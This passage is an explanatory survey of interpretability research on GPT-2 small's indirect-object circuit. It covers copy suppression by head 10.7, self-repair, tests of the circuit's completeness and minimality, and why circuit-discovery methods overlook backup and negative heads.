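The pattern also appeared in real text. In 78% of cases where head 10.7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. In 42% of cases, the attended token was in the top ten but the head suppressed another token more, usually a close variant such as a plural or a capitalized form. The head therefore seems to suppress a word along with its close variants.

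For the attention step, the calculation was

unembedding of the predicted token × query-key matrix of 10.7 × early representation of a token in the text.

Each row of this second table belongs to one predicted token, and its entries score how strongly 10.7 attends to each token in the text when earlier layers predict that row's token. The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.7% of rows, so when earlier layers predict "love", the head attends to "love" more than to any other token in the vocabulary.

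Head 10.7 responds mainly to the token the model is predicting, and much less to the current input token. The diagonal alone does not show this, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to convert its final state into predictions. A head that looks for earlier copies of the current token might therefore produce the same diagonal. When the researchers replaced the predicted token's unembedding with the ordinary representation of an input token, the typical diagonal entry fell from first place in its row to between 60th and 80th. Head 3.0, which does look for duplicates of the current token, shows the opposite pattern.

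Both calculations give the head unusually clean inputs. In a real sentence, its query also contains information about grammar, position and everything else that earlier layers have written. The tables show what head 10.7 can do with a clear prediction, but not how much of its behaviour in real text comes from doing this.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

To estimate that share, McDougall and colleagues built a stripped-down version of 10.7 that can do little except suppress copying. They call the procedure copy-suppression-preserving ablation. It restricts the head in two ways:

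- It lets through information only from the 5% of tokens in the text that the earlier layers consider most likely to come next. For all other tokens it substitutes an average.
- From each remaining token, it keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own score. If 10.7 attends to "love", it may write against "love" but may not change anything else.

They then compared the model's predictions with the full head, with the stripped-down head and with the head's direct effect removed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

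KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q).

Here p is a token's probability in the intact model and q its probability after the intervention. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

1 − (average KL with the stripped-down head ÷ average KL with the direct effect removed).

The stripped-down version of head 10.7 preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect. For example, the share would be 77% if removing the direct effect produced an average divergence of 0.010 and the stripped-down head produced 0.0023. Restricting only the attended tokens preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss came from discarding what 10.7 writes besides the suppression of the attended token. On the 1% of predictions that the head affects most, the stripped-down version preserved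 88.1%.

The 76.9% is a share of the change in the model's output probabilities, averaged over a large amount of text. It does not mean that 10.7 suppresses copying 76.9% of the time, or that someone could predict 76.9% of the head's behaviour from the three-step description. The stripped-down version still uses the attention weights that the real head computes, so the ablation doesn't explain how strongly 10.7 will suppress a given word. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely when or how much the head does so.

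In a stricter experiment, the researchers recalculated the head's attention to each token using only the part of the query along that token's unembedding direction, and left the output untouched. This preserved only 25% of the effect. Including closely related tokens and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. In most of the worst remaining failures, the unmodified head attended most to a capitalized word. They suggest that their method failed to detect copy suppression of names in these cases, but they also conclude that head 10.7 has other important functions.

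How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains also depends on the measure. Copy suppression explained 82% of the head's average reduction in loss, but only 45% of the absolute changes in loss, where improvements and deteriorations cannot cancel. The head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better. Many of these changes involve improbable tokens, which affect the loss if one of them is the correct next token but barely affect the KL divergence.

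The paper says that copy suppression explains "at least 76.9%" of the head's role. That is too strong, because the same ablation preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other late heads, which nobody thinks are mainly suppressing copies. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head tested, and the weight calculations and the ablation together make a good case that copy suppression is its main job, but the exact percentage comes from a fairly lenient test.

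### How suppression produces self-repair

Copy suppression explains why the negative name movers help the model recover when an experimenter removes the primary name movers. In the intact model, heads 9.6 and 9.9 write "Mary" into the residual stream, and 10.7 and 11.10 then attend to "Mary" and lower its score. Without the primary name movers, the stream contains a much weaker prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads attend to the name less and suppress it less, which restores part of the lost logit difference. Backup heads also raise the logit difference, but they do so by attending to "Mary" more.

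To divide the recovery among components, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers. A component's share of the self-repair is

(contribution after − contribution before) ÷ sum of the same difference over all later components.

For example, a head that goes from −1.0 to −0.2 contributes 0.8 to the recovery. If the changes in all later components add up to 2.0, its share is 40%. By this calculation, the two negative heads together accounted for 39%.

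The denominator is a net total, so any later component that hurts the answer more after the removal reduces the total and increases the other components' shares. The paper is also inconsistent about which heads were removed. The text refers to all three primary name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9, and head 10.0 appears among the heads that respond. If 10.0 was not removed, part of the measured self-repair came from a primary name mover, and removing all three might give a different share.

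To test whether the name movers cause the negative heads to single out "Mary", the researchers replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using its counterpart from a sentence with three unrelated names. Attention to "Mary" then exceeded attention to the first "John" by only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, which is strong evidence that the name movers cause the preference. A head that attends equally to both names lowers both scores by similar amounts and hardly affects the difference between them.

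It is less clear which part of the name movers' output matters. Adding more of the part along the "Mary" direction made the negative heads attend more to "Mary". But when McDougall and colleagues broke down head 10.7's preference for "Mary" over "John" into its sources, the part perpendicular to that direction contributed slightly more than the part along it. The self-repair therefore depends on the name movers, but only partly through the kind of signal that the weight calculations describe.

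### How the two negative heads interact

Head 11.10 comes one layer after 10.7 and partly backs it up. Once 10.7 has lowered a token's score, 11.10 has less of a prediction left to suppress, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more. McDougall and colleagues estimated that up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss passes through 11.10. Letting that connection work normally while blocking the other indirect paths cut the increase in loss from 0.0016 to 0.0008, but to their surprise, the KL divergence hardly changed. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) analyzed the weights and also found a strong match between what 10.7 writes and what 11.10 reads for its query.

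Ahmad and colleagues found the same dependence in their dose experiments. They gradually shifted the output of heads 9.6 and 9.9 from the right name towards the other one and measured how ten later heads responded. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2, at −0.13. A slope of −0.89 means that reducing the name movers' preference for "Mary" from its normal level to zero raised 10.7's contribution to the logit difference by 0.89.

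Head 11.10 at first seemed an exception, because its response was curved and its slope was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers controlled 10.7 together with the two name movers, 11.10 followed a nearly straight line with a slope of −0.27. Without that control, 10.7 had absorbed most of the change before it reached 11.10.

The ten slopes sum to 1.30, and the two negative heads account for 71% of that. McDougall and colleagues reported a much lower share, 39%, but the two figures measure different things. The slopes include effects that pass through later heads, so they can overlap, and they leave out the MLPs. They also describe a gradual swap between two names, with head 10.0 free to respond, rather than the removal of the name movers. The negative heads' share of the self-repair depends on how an experimenter disturbs the name movers and which responses the experimenter counts,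 so 39% is not a fixed property of GPT-2 small.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that the slopes were larger for heads whose query weights more closely matched the name movers' output, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Key and value weights showed no such relationship. This fits the idea that the name movers influence later heads by changing where they attend. The choice of reference affected which heads met the researchers' criteria, and all ten met them under the alternative.

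### Negative heads in other models and tasks

Researchers had already found "anti-induction" heads, which work against the induction heads when a sequence of random tokens repeats, lowering the score of the token that came next the first time. McDougall and colleagues suspected that these heads were suppressing the copies that induction heads predict. Across several families of models, heads that wrote more strongly against the right name in the indirect-object task also tended to do the same to the repeated token. Head 10.7 ranked first on both. The correlation covers only heads that were negative on both tasks, but it suggests that the "negative name mover" label describes one use of a more general mechanism.

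McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in models as large as Pythia-6B. In GPT-2 medium, they applied their attention calculation to every head, and the two that stood out most were among the three heads that wrote most strongly against the right answer on the indirect-object task. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models also have heads that suppress copying in ordinary text, but each has a much weaker effect. On the indirect-object task, the Llama models showed no clear division between positive and negative heads, and they may solve it in another way. The evidence for all these models concerns the heads' effect on the output, and the detailed mechanism has been worked out only for GPT-2 small.

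Head 10.7 also appears in research on how models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact they learned in training. When a prompt contains a false claim about a well-known product, for example, some heads favour the true answer over the false one. These heads may selectively suppress false statements, or they may suppress copying of any kind, in which case they should also suppress a true statement in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) compares these explanations and reports evidence that the heads have only a limited ability to single out false statements. Copy suppression predicts this result, since none of its three steps depends on whether the copied word is true.

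Heads that write against the right answer also appear when a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads involved into writers, which support the answer, and cancellers, which oppose it. In 20 of 27 cases, a canceller's output against the answer came mainly from the content of the examples and the question. But cancellers attended less than writers to the answers in the examples and more to the formatting at the start of the prompt. Cancellers resemble the negative name movers in their effect on the output, but this evidence doesn't show that they detect and suppress an earlier layer's prediction.

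### Why training produces heads that suppress

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for why such heads form, all of which they describe as speculative. The first, which is close to the original hedging idea, is that the heads keep the model from becoming overconfident. In ordinary text, heads 10.7 and 11.10 spread probability over more tokens, while most heads concentrate it. Head 8.10 also spreads probability, although the published circuit lists it as an S-inhibition head.

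The researchers also report that head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident. But they add that removing the head turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. These claims contradict each other, because removing a head that lowers the model's confidence should raise it. Even if the head improves calibration, this could be a side effect of copy suppression.

Their second explanation is that early heads learn a crude rule and later heads correct it. Most words are more likely to appear in a text once they have appeared before, so copying recent words is a useful first guess, but it is often wrong. For example, it would complete "All's fair in love and" with "love". The third explanation applies only to models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them. These models tend by default to predict the current token again, which a negative head could counteract. This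 may help explain why the strongest examples are in GPT-2 models, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models use separate matrices and also have negative heads.

McDougall and colleagues proposed testing the second explanation by checking whether suppression appears in training along with copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) has since tracked performance on the indirect-object task during the training of several Pythia models. Early in training, the models went through a period of choosing the wrong name more often than the right one. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose "Mary" over "John" only 32% of the time, although its general text prediction was still improving.

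During this phase, a group of heads copied the repeated name to the output. Replacing their sentence-specific output with an average raised the logit difference by 0.80. When the researchers changed the name at the first "John", the heads copied the new name instead, so they were passing on the identity of the name. The head that most lowers the repeated name's score in the fully trained model gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at this point and had almost no direct effect on that name's score. Both the attention and the effect grew as the model's accuracy recovered.

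Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted that head's final weights into the early model. Depending on the model's size, the transplant produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that the model would otherwise have made by the end of training. So in these models copying came first, and a head that suppresses copying later corrected much of the error. This supports the second explanation, but the Pythia head lowers "John", the wrong answer, while 10.7 and 11.10 lower "Mary". The Pythia head might also just detect that a name has been repeated, whereas 10.7 responds to a prediction from earlier layers.

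*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) studied small transformers trained to sort lists and found one head that copies tokens and another that suppresses them. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head has no access to the copying head's output and cannot be responding to its errors. It makes small adjustments to that output. In one training run, the suppressing head originally handled part of the vocabulary itself, and its range gradually shrank before it switched to suppression. In GPT-2 small, the first step of copy suppression is detecting an earlier prediction. At least in this small model, a suppressing head can develop without an earlier prediction to detect.

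## How incomplete the published circuit is

The published circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's normal logit difference when every other head is ablated. Wang and colleagues call this agreement with the whole model "faithfulness". But a faithful circuit can still lack half of the mechanism, so they also devised a test of completeness.

### Two circuits in parallel

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that share no components. Each is a chain in which every link is necessary, and the model gets the answer right as long as either chain works. A researcher who has found only C₁ can ablate everything else, including C₂, and still see full performance, so C₁ gets a perfect result on the faithfulness test even though half of the mechanism is missing.

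The completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model, and then compares the two again. For a circuit C, a model M and a set K of heads from the circuit, the incompleteness score is

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|,

where F is the average logit difference and the backslash means "without". If a circuit contains everything the model uses, the score should be small for every choice of K.

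To put numbers on the example, suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one chain works and 0 when neither does.

| Circuit the researcher found | Heads removed (K) | Circuit without K | Model without K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ only | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ only | C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the faithfulness test, which C₁ passes. The second row shows that the researcher's circuit omits C₂, because once C₁ is removed, the model can still use C₂ but the circuit has no components left.

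Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In GPT-2 small's handling of the indirect-object task, they found that these gates almost always joined components with the same function. They measure completeness more simply, by removing the whole circuit and checking how badly the model then performs. In the example, removing C₁ does no damage, which shows that something is missing from it.

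The simpler test avoids having to choose K, which Chen and colleagues see as a weakness of the original score, since a small sample of sets may give an unreliable result. But a circuit that explains very little can also pass this test. A circuit with only one link from C₁ and one from C₂ would pass because removing both links breaks the model, even though those two links cannot do the task by themselves. The simpler test therefore has to be combined with a test of faithfulness.

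### Three searches for a bad case

A list of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. To look for subsets that would show the circuit was incomplete, Wang and colleagues drew ten at random, removed one whole class of heads at a time, and built up others by a greedy search. The random sets and the classes all gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete, but the greedy search reached a score of 3.09.

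When the same few heads were removed from both the circuit and the model, the gap between their logit differences was 87% of the model's normal logit difference, which is how far it scores "Mary" above "John". The circuit also keeps 87% of the model's performance, but the matching figures are a coincidence.

The greedy search starts with an empty set. At each step it draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds the one with the largest effect. The researchers ran the search ten times and kept the sets with the highest incompleteness scores, including sets from intermediate steps.

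The paper defines "largest effect" in two ways. According to the main text, the search maximized the incompleteness score. The procedure in the appendix instead picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's logit difference, without comparing the circuit with the model. If the researchers used the second procedure, they were not searching directly for the worst case. Either way, the search covered only a small part of the possible sets, so some sets may score above 3.09.

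The appendix lists four of the sets:

| Set | Heads removed, by class |
|---|---|
| 1 | Primary name movers 9.6 and 9.9; induction heads 5.5 and 5.8; previous token head 2.2 |
| 2 | Primary name mover 9.9; negative heads 10.7 and 11.10; S-inhibition head 8.6; induction head 5.8; previous token head 4.11 |
| 3 | Negative head 10.7; induction head 5.5; previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11 |
| 4 | Primary name mover 9.9; negative heads 10.7 and 11.10; backup head 11.2; duplicate token head 3.0; induction head 5.8; previous token head 2.2 |

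Wang and colleagues could not tell from these sets what the circuit is missing. If removing all the name movers had produced a large score, the obvious conclusion would be that the model has other heads that copy names. But Set 2 weakens the detection of the repeated name, the signal that turns attention away from it, the copying and the suppression all at once, so the model might be compensating at any one or more of these steps. The score is also an absolute value, so it does not show whether the model or the circuit did better.

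All four sets include at least one induction head and one previous token head, which help to locate the first "John". GPT-2 small may have other heads that do this job but are not on the list. But removing either class alone gave a small score, so the gap would have to depend on removing other heads too. There are also only four sets, and a greedy search tends to pick heads that matter a lot, whether or not the model has substitutes for them.

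The good result from the random sets is weaker evidence than it seems. If 5% of all subsets were bad, ten random draws would miss them about 60% of the time. The draws were also unlikely to resemble the sets the greedy search found, which contain four to seven heads. If every subset was equally likely, a random set would contain 13 heads on average, and only about 1.4% of subsets have seven or fewer.

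The result for whole classes is also less clear than the paper suggests. Without the three primary name movers, the whole model has a logit difference of about 3.38 and the circuit has 2.11. The incompleteness score, which is the gap between them, would then be about 1.27, more than a third of the whole model's normal logit difference of 3.56. However, the two figures may come from different runs. In the table that contains the 2.11, the circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 with nothing removed, but it should have about 3.10 if it keeps 87% of the model's 3.56. If 2.62 is right, the circuit keeps only 74% of the model's performance.

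### The 13-head circuit

Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on their smaller circuit, which has no backup, negative or fuzzy heads. It failed even the easy completeness tests, although it had matched the whole model more closely than the 26-head circuit. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, the model's logit difference was often much higher than the small circuit's.

When the primary name movers are removed, the whole model still has its backup heads, but the 13-head circuit has no other heads that copy names, so it should lose nearly all of its preference for "Mary". The backup heads correspond to the missing second chain in the two-chain example.

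The two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. That search records only the worst sets it finds, so one serious gap is enough to produce a large score, however many other gaps the 13 extra heads have closed. The larger circuit includes substitutes for the name movers and matches the model in more of the cases a researcher would think to test, but it does not describe what the model does when an experimenter disables an arbitrary combination of heads.

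### How much each head adds

A complete circuit could still contain heads that do nothing, since the list of all 144 heads would pass any completeness test that only removes heads. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for minimality. For each head v on the list, they looked for a set K of other heads that gives a large value of

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|.

This is the change in the circuit's logit difference when v is removed after K. In the two-chain example, removing one link of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ still works, but that link becomes essential once C₂ is removed. Likewise, testing a backup head requires first removing the heads it replaces.

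For most heads, K was the rest of the head's class. The results therefore also show what happens to the circuit when an entire class is missing:

| Heads removed from the 26-head circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Three primary name movers | 2.11 |
| Two previous token heads | 1.31 |
| Four induction heads | 0.97 |
| Three duplicate token heads | 0.60 |
| Four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
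| Two negative name movers | 4.07 |
| All primary, backup and negative name movers | 0.41 |

Removing the primary name movers reduces performance less than removing any other class of heads that contributes to the correct answer, because the backup name movers in the circuit compensate for much of the loss. The circuit has no such backups for the S-inhibition heads, and removing them eliminates almost all of its performance.

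Individual backup heads add little. With every other primary, backup and negative name mover removed, removing head 9.0 lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and removing head 11.9 instead gives the same figures. That drop of 0.04 is about 1.1% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues concluded that all 26 heads matter because each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of that value.

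This is a low threshold, and they could choose a different K for each head. To show an effect for the fuzzy induction head 5.8, for example, they first removed both negative heads. They do not report scores for heads outside the list with K chosen as carefully. The test is good evidence that the listed heads do something, but it cannot show that the line between listed and unlisted heads is in the right place.

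A large minimality score also doesn't mean that a head helps. With heads 9.9 and 10.0 already missing, removing 9.6 raises the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, even though 9.6 copies the correct name. Perhaps the negative heads suppress that name less once 9.6 stops writing it, and this more than makes up for losing 9.6's own contribution.

The negative heads have the clearest effect of this kind. Removing both raises the circuit's score to 4.07, above the whole model's 3.56. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports that mean-ablating them also moves the whole model towards the right answer, by 2.27 on average. Removing the three primary name movers as well reduced the net shift to 0.14.

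These opposing effects are another reason to distrust a close match between a circuit and the model. The 13-head circuit lacks some heads that promote "Mary" and the two that most suppress it. Omitting the first group lowers the circuit's logit difference and omitting the second raises it, so the errors may partly cancel and leave a total close to the model's. A researcher who judged only by faithfulness would then prefer the less complete circuit.

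### What the list leaves out by design

None of these tests could detect missing MLPs, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running in both the circuit and the model. The circuit they tested was therefore 26 heads plus all 12 MLP layers. In separate tests, knocking out the first layer's MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, while knocking out any one of the other eleven made little difference. Knocking out all eleven together, however, made the model favour the wrong name. The later MLPs therefore matter as a group, but the published circuit does not explain what they contribute.

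The list also omits heads that fell below the researchers' arbitrary cut-off for backups, and some of these may matter when other heads are missing. On their own measure, Gong and colleagues reduced the incompleteness of one circuit from 0.47 to 0.24 by adding heads that become more important once the primary name movers are removed.

The circuit also includes each head only at particular positions. The duplicate token heads, for example, belong to it only at the second "John", and the experimenters replace their output at other words with an average. The circuit therefore includes 18% of the heads but only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

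### Changed prompts

Wang and colleagues built and tested the circuit on 15 sentence templates. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice, the whole model's logit difference dropped to 1.23 and it preferred "John" 23% of the time. Adding another mention of "John" instead left the logit difference at 3.64. The drop supports their claim that the model looks for repeated names. But if the model only discarded repeated names, it would have no name left to choose. It still preferred "Mary" 77% of the time, so it must also be using other information.

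In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the published circuit outscored the full model on two variants of the task that repeat "Mary" as well as "John", and it chose the right name almost every time. The paper counts this lead as a failure of faithfulness, since the circuit is supposed to reproduce what the model does. The knockout procedure may explain the lead. The circuit keeps the heads that detect repetition only at the second "John", and replacing their output elsewhere with averages probably erases the evidence that "Mary" was repeated too. If so, the circuit has only one repeated name to avoid, while the model has to choose between two.

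The circuit can also fail on ordinary task sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 task sentences with each of 1,000 others, which supplied the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. It measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions for each of the million pairs. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The average was 2.09 for a published circuit for another GPT-2 small task, completing a range of years.

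The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Their figures are not comparable with the 87% because KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, not just two names. Their replacement values also came from sentences that could mention a different place and object, which is a harsher test than averaging within a template.

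Even the order of the names affects how the model finds the answer. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by working out which earlier signals caused each head's attention. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether "Mary" or "John" came first, and the wording of the template made little difference. The groups shared many signals, but head 9.9 received very different ones. When "John" came first, several heads marked "Mary" as the second item of a pair, and 9.9 used that mark to find the name. When "Mary" came first, 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

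Larger changes to the sentences can require different circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of the task by changing the number of people, the grammar or the kind of name. They used an automated method to find a circuit for each variant, then tested the circuits on each other's sentences. In GPT-2 small, the circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of variants, and in neither direction for the seventh. They did not test the published list of 26 heads, but their results give little reason to expect it to hold for every sentence that should be completed with an indirect object.

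## Why discovery methods overlook backup and negative heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing all three primary name movers at once. Most automated methods instead score each component, or each connection between components, while nearly everything else in the model still works. A backup head can look useless on that kind of score, and the head it backs up can look unimportant. Removing a negative head, by contrast, has a large effect, but many methods count it as an improvement.

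### How the methods select components

The main methods all compare a task sentence with a corrupted one, such as the sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, and take replacement values from the corrupted sentence.

ACDC, the algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, prunes connections one at a time. It begins with the whole model and works backwards from the output. For each connection into a component, it does the following:

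1. It replaces the value that the connection carries with the value from the corrupted sentence.
2. It measures how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the full model, using the KL divergence.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, it leaves the replacement in place for the rest of the run. Otherwise it restores the connection.

Each test depends on what the algorithm has already removed, because earlier removals stay in place. The search runs from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower ones. On one of their other tasks, the researchers found that the search order affected the results.

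Attribution patching avoids running the model again for every component. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes as a component's activation changes:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient at the clean activation.

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component on a pair of sentences. This saves a lot of computation when the components are small, because there are so many of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model. The method assumes that the gradient is constant between the clean and corrupted activations. The integrated-gradient form relaxes this assumption by averaging the gradient over several points in between.

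Mask learning gives every component or connection an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 keeps the clean activation, a weight of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one, and a weight in between mixes the two. An optimizer adjusts all the weights together to keep the output close to the model's, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible to zero. Subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted for their comparison, learns weights for components, and Edge Pruning learns them for connections.

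### A toy model of a backup

Suppose a model's output is

q + (1 − q)b,

where q is the strength of the primary path, from 0 to 1, and b is what the backup can supply. The backup contributes (1 − q)b, so it adds nothing while the primary path is at full strength. With b = 0.9, the possible outputs are:

| Primary path | Backup | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Working (q = 1) | Working | 1 |
| Working (q = 1) | Removed | 1 |
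| Removed (q = 0) | Working | 0.9 |
| Removed (q = 0) | Removed | 0 |

Removing the backup from the intact model changes nothing, so ablation gives it an importance of zero. The gradient is also zero when q = 1, because the derivative of the output with respect to b is 1 − q. When q = 0, the derivative is 1 and the backup produces the entire output.

The primary path is also underrated. Removing it lowers the output by only 0.1, because the backup makes up the rest, and the derivative with respect to q is also 1 − b, or 0.1. The primary path therefore scores 0.1 and the backup scores 0, although removing both lowers the output by 1. With a perfect backup, both would score 0.

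Which components a pruning algorithm keeps depends on the order in which it tests them. If it tests the backup first, it can remove the backup without any loss, and then has to keep the primary path. If it tests the primary path first and its threshold allows a loss of 0.1, it removes that path and keeps the backup. In GPT-2 small, ACDC tests the output connections of six of the eight published backups before those of any primary name mover. The name movers are still writing to the output at that point, so the backups seem most dispensable. A learned mask would probably keep only the primary path, since that path alone reproduces the output exactly and keeping a second component would increase the penalty.

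For integrated gradients, the result depends on what changes during the integration. If only the backup's activation changes, q stays at 1 and the gradient is zero at every point. If the whole input moves from corrupted to clean and both components grow in proportion, the backup gets a score of 0.45 and the primary path 0.55, which add up to the full output. The components of a real model do not grow in proportion, so changing the whole input may still miss some backups, but it at least includes states in which the primary path is weak.

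### AND, OR and additive combinations

When q and b can only be 0 or 1, the toy model is an OR gate, like the two parallel circuits in the completeness example. Chen and colleagues compare this with two other ways in which inputs can combine. They built all three in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, each of which outputs 1 (or, in the additive case, 1 and 1.5). If x is the sum of the heads' outputs and ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero, the gates are:

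| Combination | Formula | Both heads | One head | Neither | Loss from corrupting one head in a clean run | Gain from restoring one head in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising corrupts part of a clean run, and denoising restores part of a corrupted run. Noising reveals both inputs to an AND gate but neither input to an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite. Both methods reveal inputs whose effects add. In the earlier toy model, restoring the backup alone raises the output from 0 to 0.9, so denoising would find it easily.

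Circuit-discovery methods mostly use noising. Under noising, attribution patching finds neither input to an OR gate, because it computes each input's score with the other input intact. ACDC and mask learning find only one input. Which one they find depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in Edge Pruning. Conmy and colleagues had already seen this in their own OR gate, where a gradient method found neither input, ACDC found one, and subnetwork probing found one along with several unnecessary nodes.

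Chen and colleagues propose using noising and denoising together. For ACDC, they add the two increases in KL divergence and compare the sum with the threshold. For attribution patching, they add the two gradient estimates, and for Edge Pruning, they learn two masks and average them. They can then sort the connections. Those found only by noising should belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to additive combinations. The sorting works only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. If one is much larger, additive connections end up in the wrong group.

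One comparison on the indirect-object task matched circuits by size, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit from GPT-2 small damaged the model's performance more than removing a circuit found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuit included more of the substitutes. The difference was largest for attribution patching.

The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. At 1,000 connections, noising alone produced about 90 more disagreements than the combination for Edge Pruning, 22 more for ACDC and 5 more for attribution patching. This fits the OR-gate explanation, because Edge Pruning and ACDC keep an arbitrary input to each gate, while attribution patching consistently omits both.

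The combination made little difference to how well the circuits reproduced the model's output, except with attribution patching, where it helped. Denoising alone did worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is therefore mainly theoretical. But including backups hardly improves a circuit's score on faithfulness tests.

Finding all their OR gates would also not necessarily identify the backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. A gate describes how several inputs affect one component, whereas a name mover suppresses a backup head by changing where the backup attends. In the circuit they recovered with ACDC, typical OR gates joined several induction heads to one S-inhibition head, or several S-inhibition heads to one backup name mover. The three primary name movers formed an additive combination at the output.

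### Hidden interactions in GPT-2 small

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured noising and denoising effects for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 task sentences, each paired with a sentence containing three unrelated names. The two effects differ by an interaction term:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on the state of everything that bypasses it. In the toy model, the equation is 0 = 0.9 − 0.9 for the backup and 0.1 = 1 − 0.9 for the primary path.

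Primary name mover 9.9 has nearly the same pattern. Restoring it in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Corrupting it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281. It therefore ranked 12th by noising instead of first. The four backup heads that behave like name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Keeping only the top 26 heads by noising would miss at least one of them.

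Denoising also misses some heads. Ranking heads by noising put all nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads in the top 26, but ranking them by denoising put only head 5.5 there, at rank 19. These heads help to locate the repeated name. The corrupted sentences have no repeated name, so restoring a single head has almost no effect without the others.

How much the rankings differ depends on the corrupted sentence. With three unrelated names, the rank correlation between the rankings was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Swapping the two names instead raised the correlation in GPT-2 small to 0.919, but noising then left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which it had previously ranked second.

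Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the primary name movers and measured the other heads' noising effects again to check whether the low-ranked backups were standing in for the name movers. Some heads behaved as the toy model predicts. The effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and those of 10.6 and 11.9 rose by 0.10 and 0.07. The effect of 11.2 changed from −0.36 to 0.24, so this head hurt the right answer in the intact model and helped it after the ablation. This supports the idea that 11.2 mostly copies the wrong name until the name movers are gone.

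But for 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, the effect changed by no more than 0.02. This may be compatible with the evidence that backups take over, although it seems to contradict it. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects after the knockout, while these are total effects, which include the responses of later heads. Head 10.10 could copy "Mary" more strongly once the name movers are gone, but its total effect would stay the same if the heads in layer 11 also compensated more for its removal. A simpler explanation for 9.0 is that it shares a layer with 9.6 and 9.9, so it cannot read their output.

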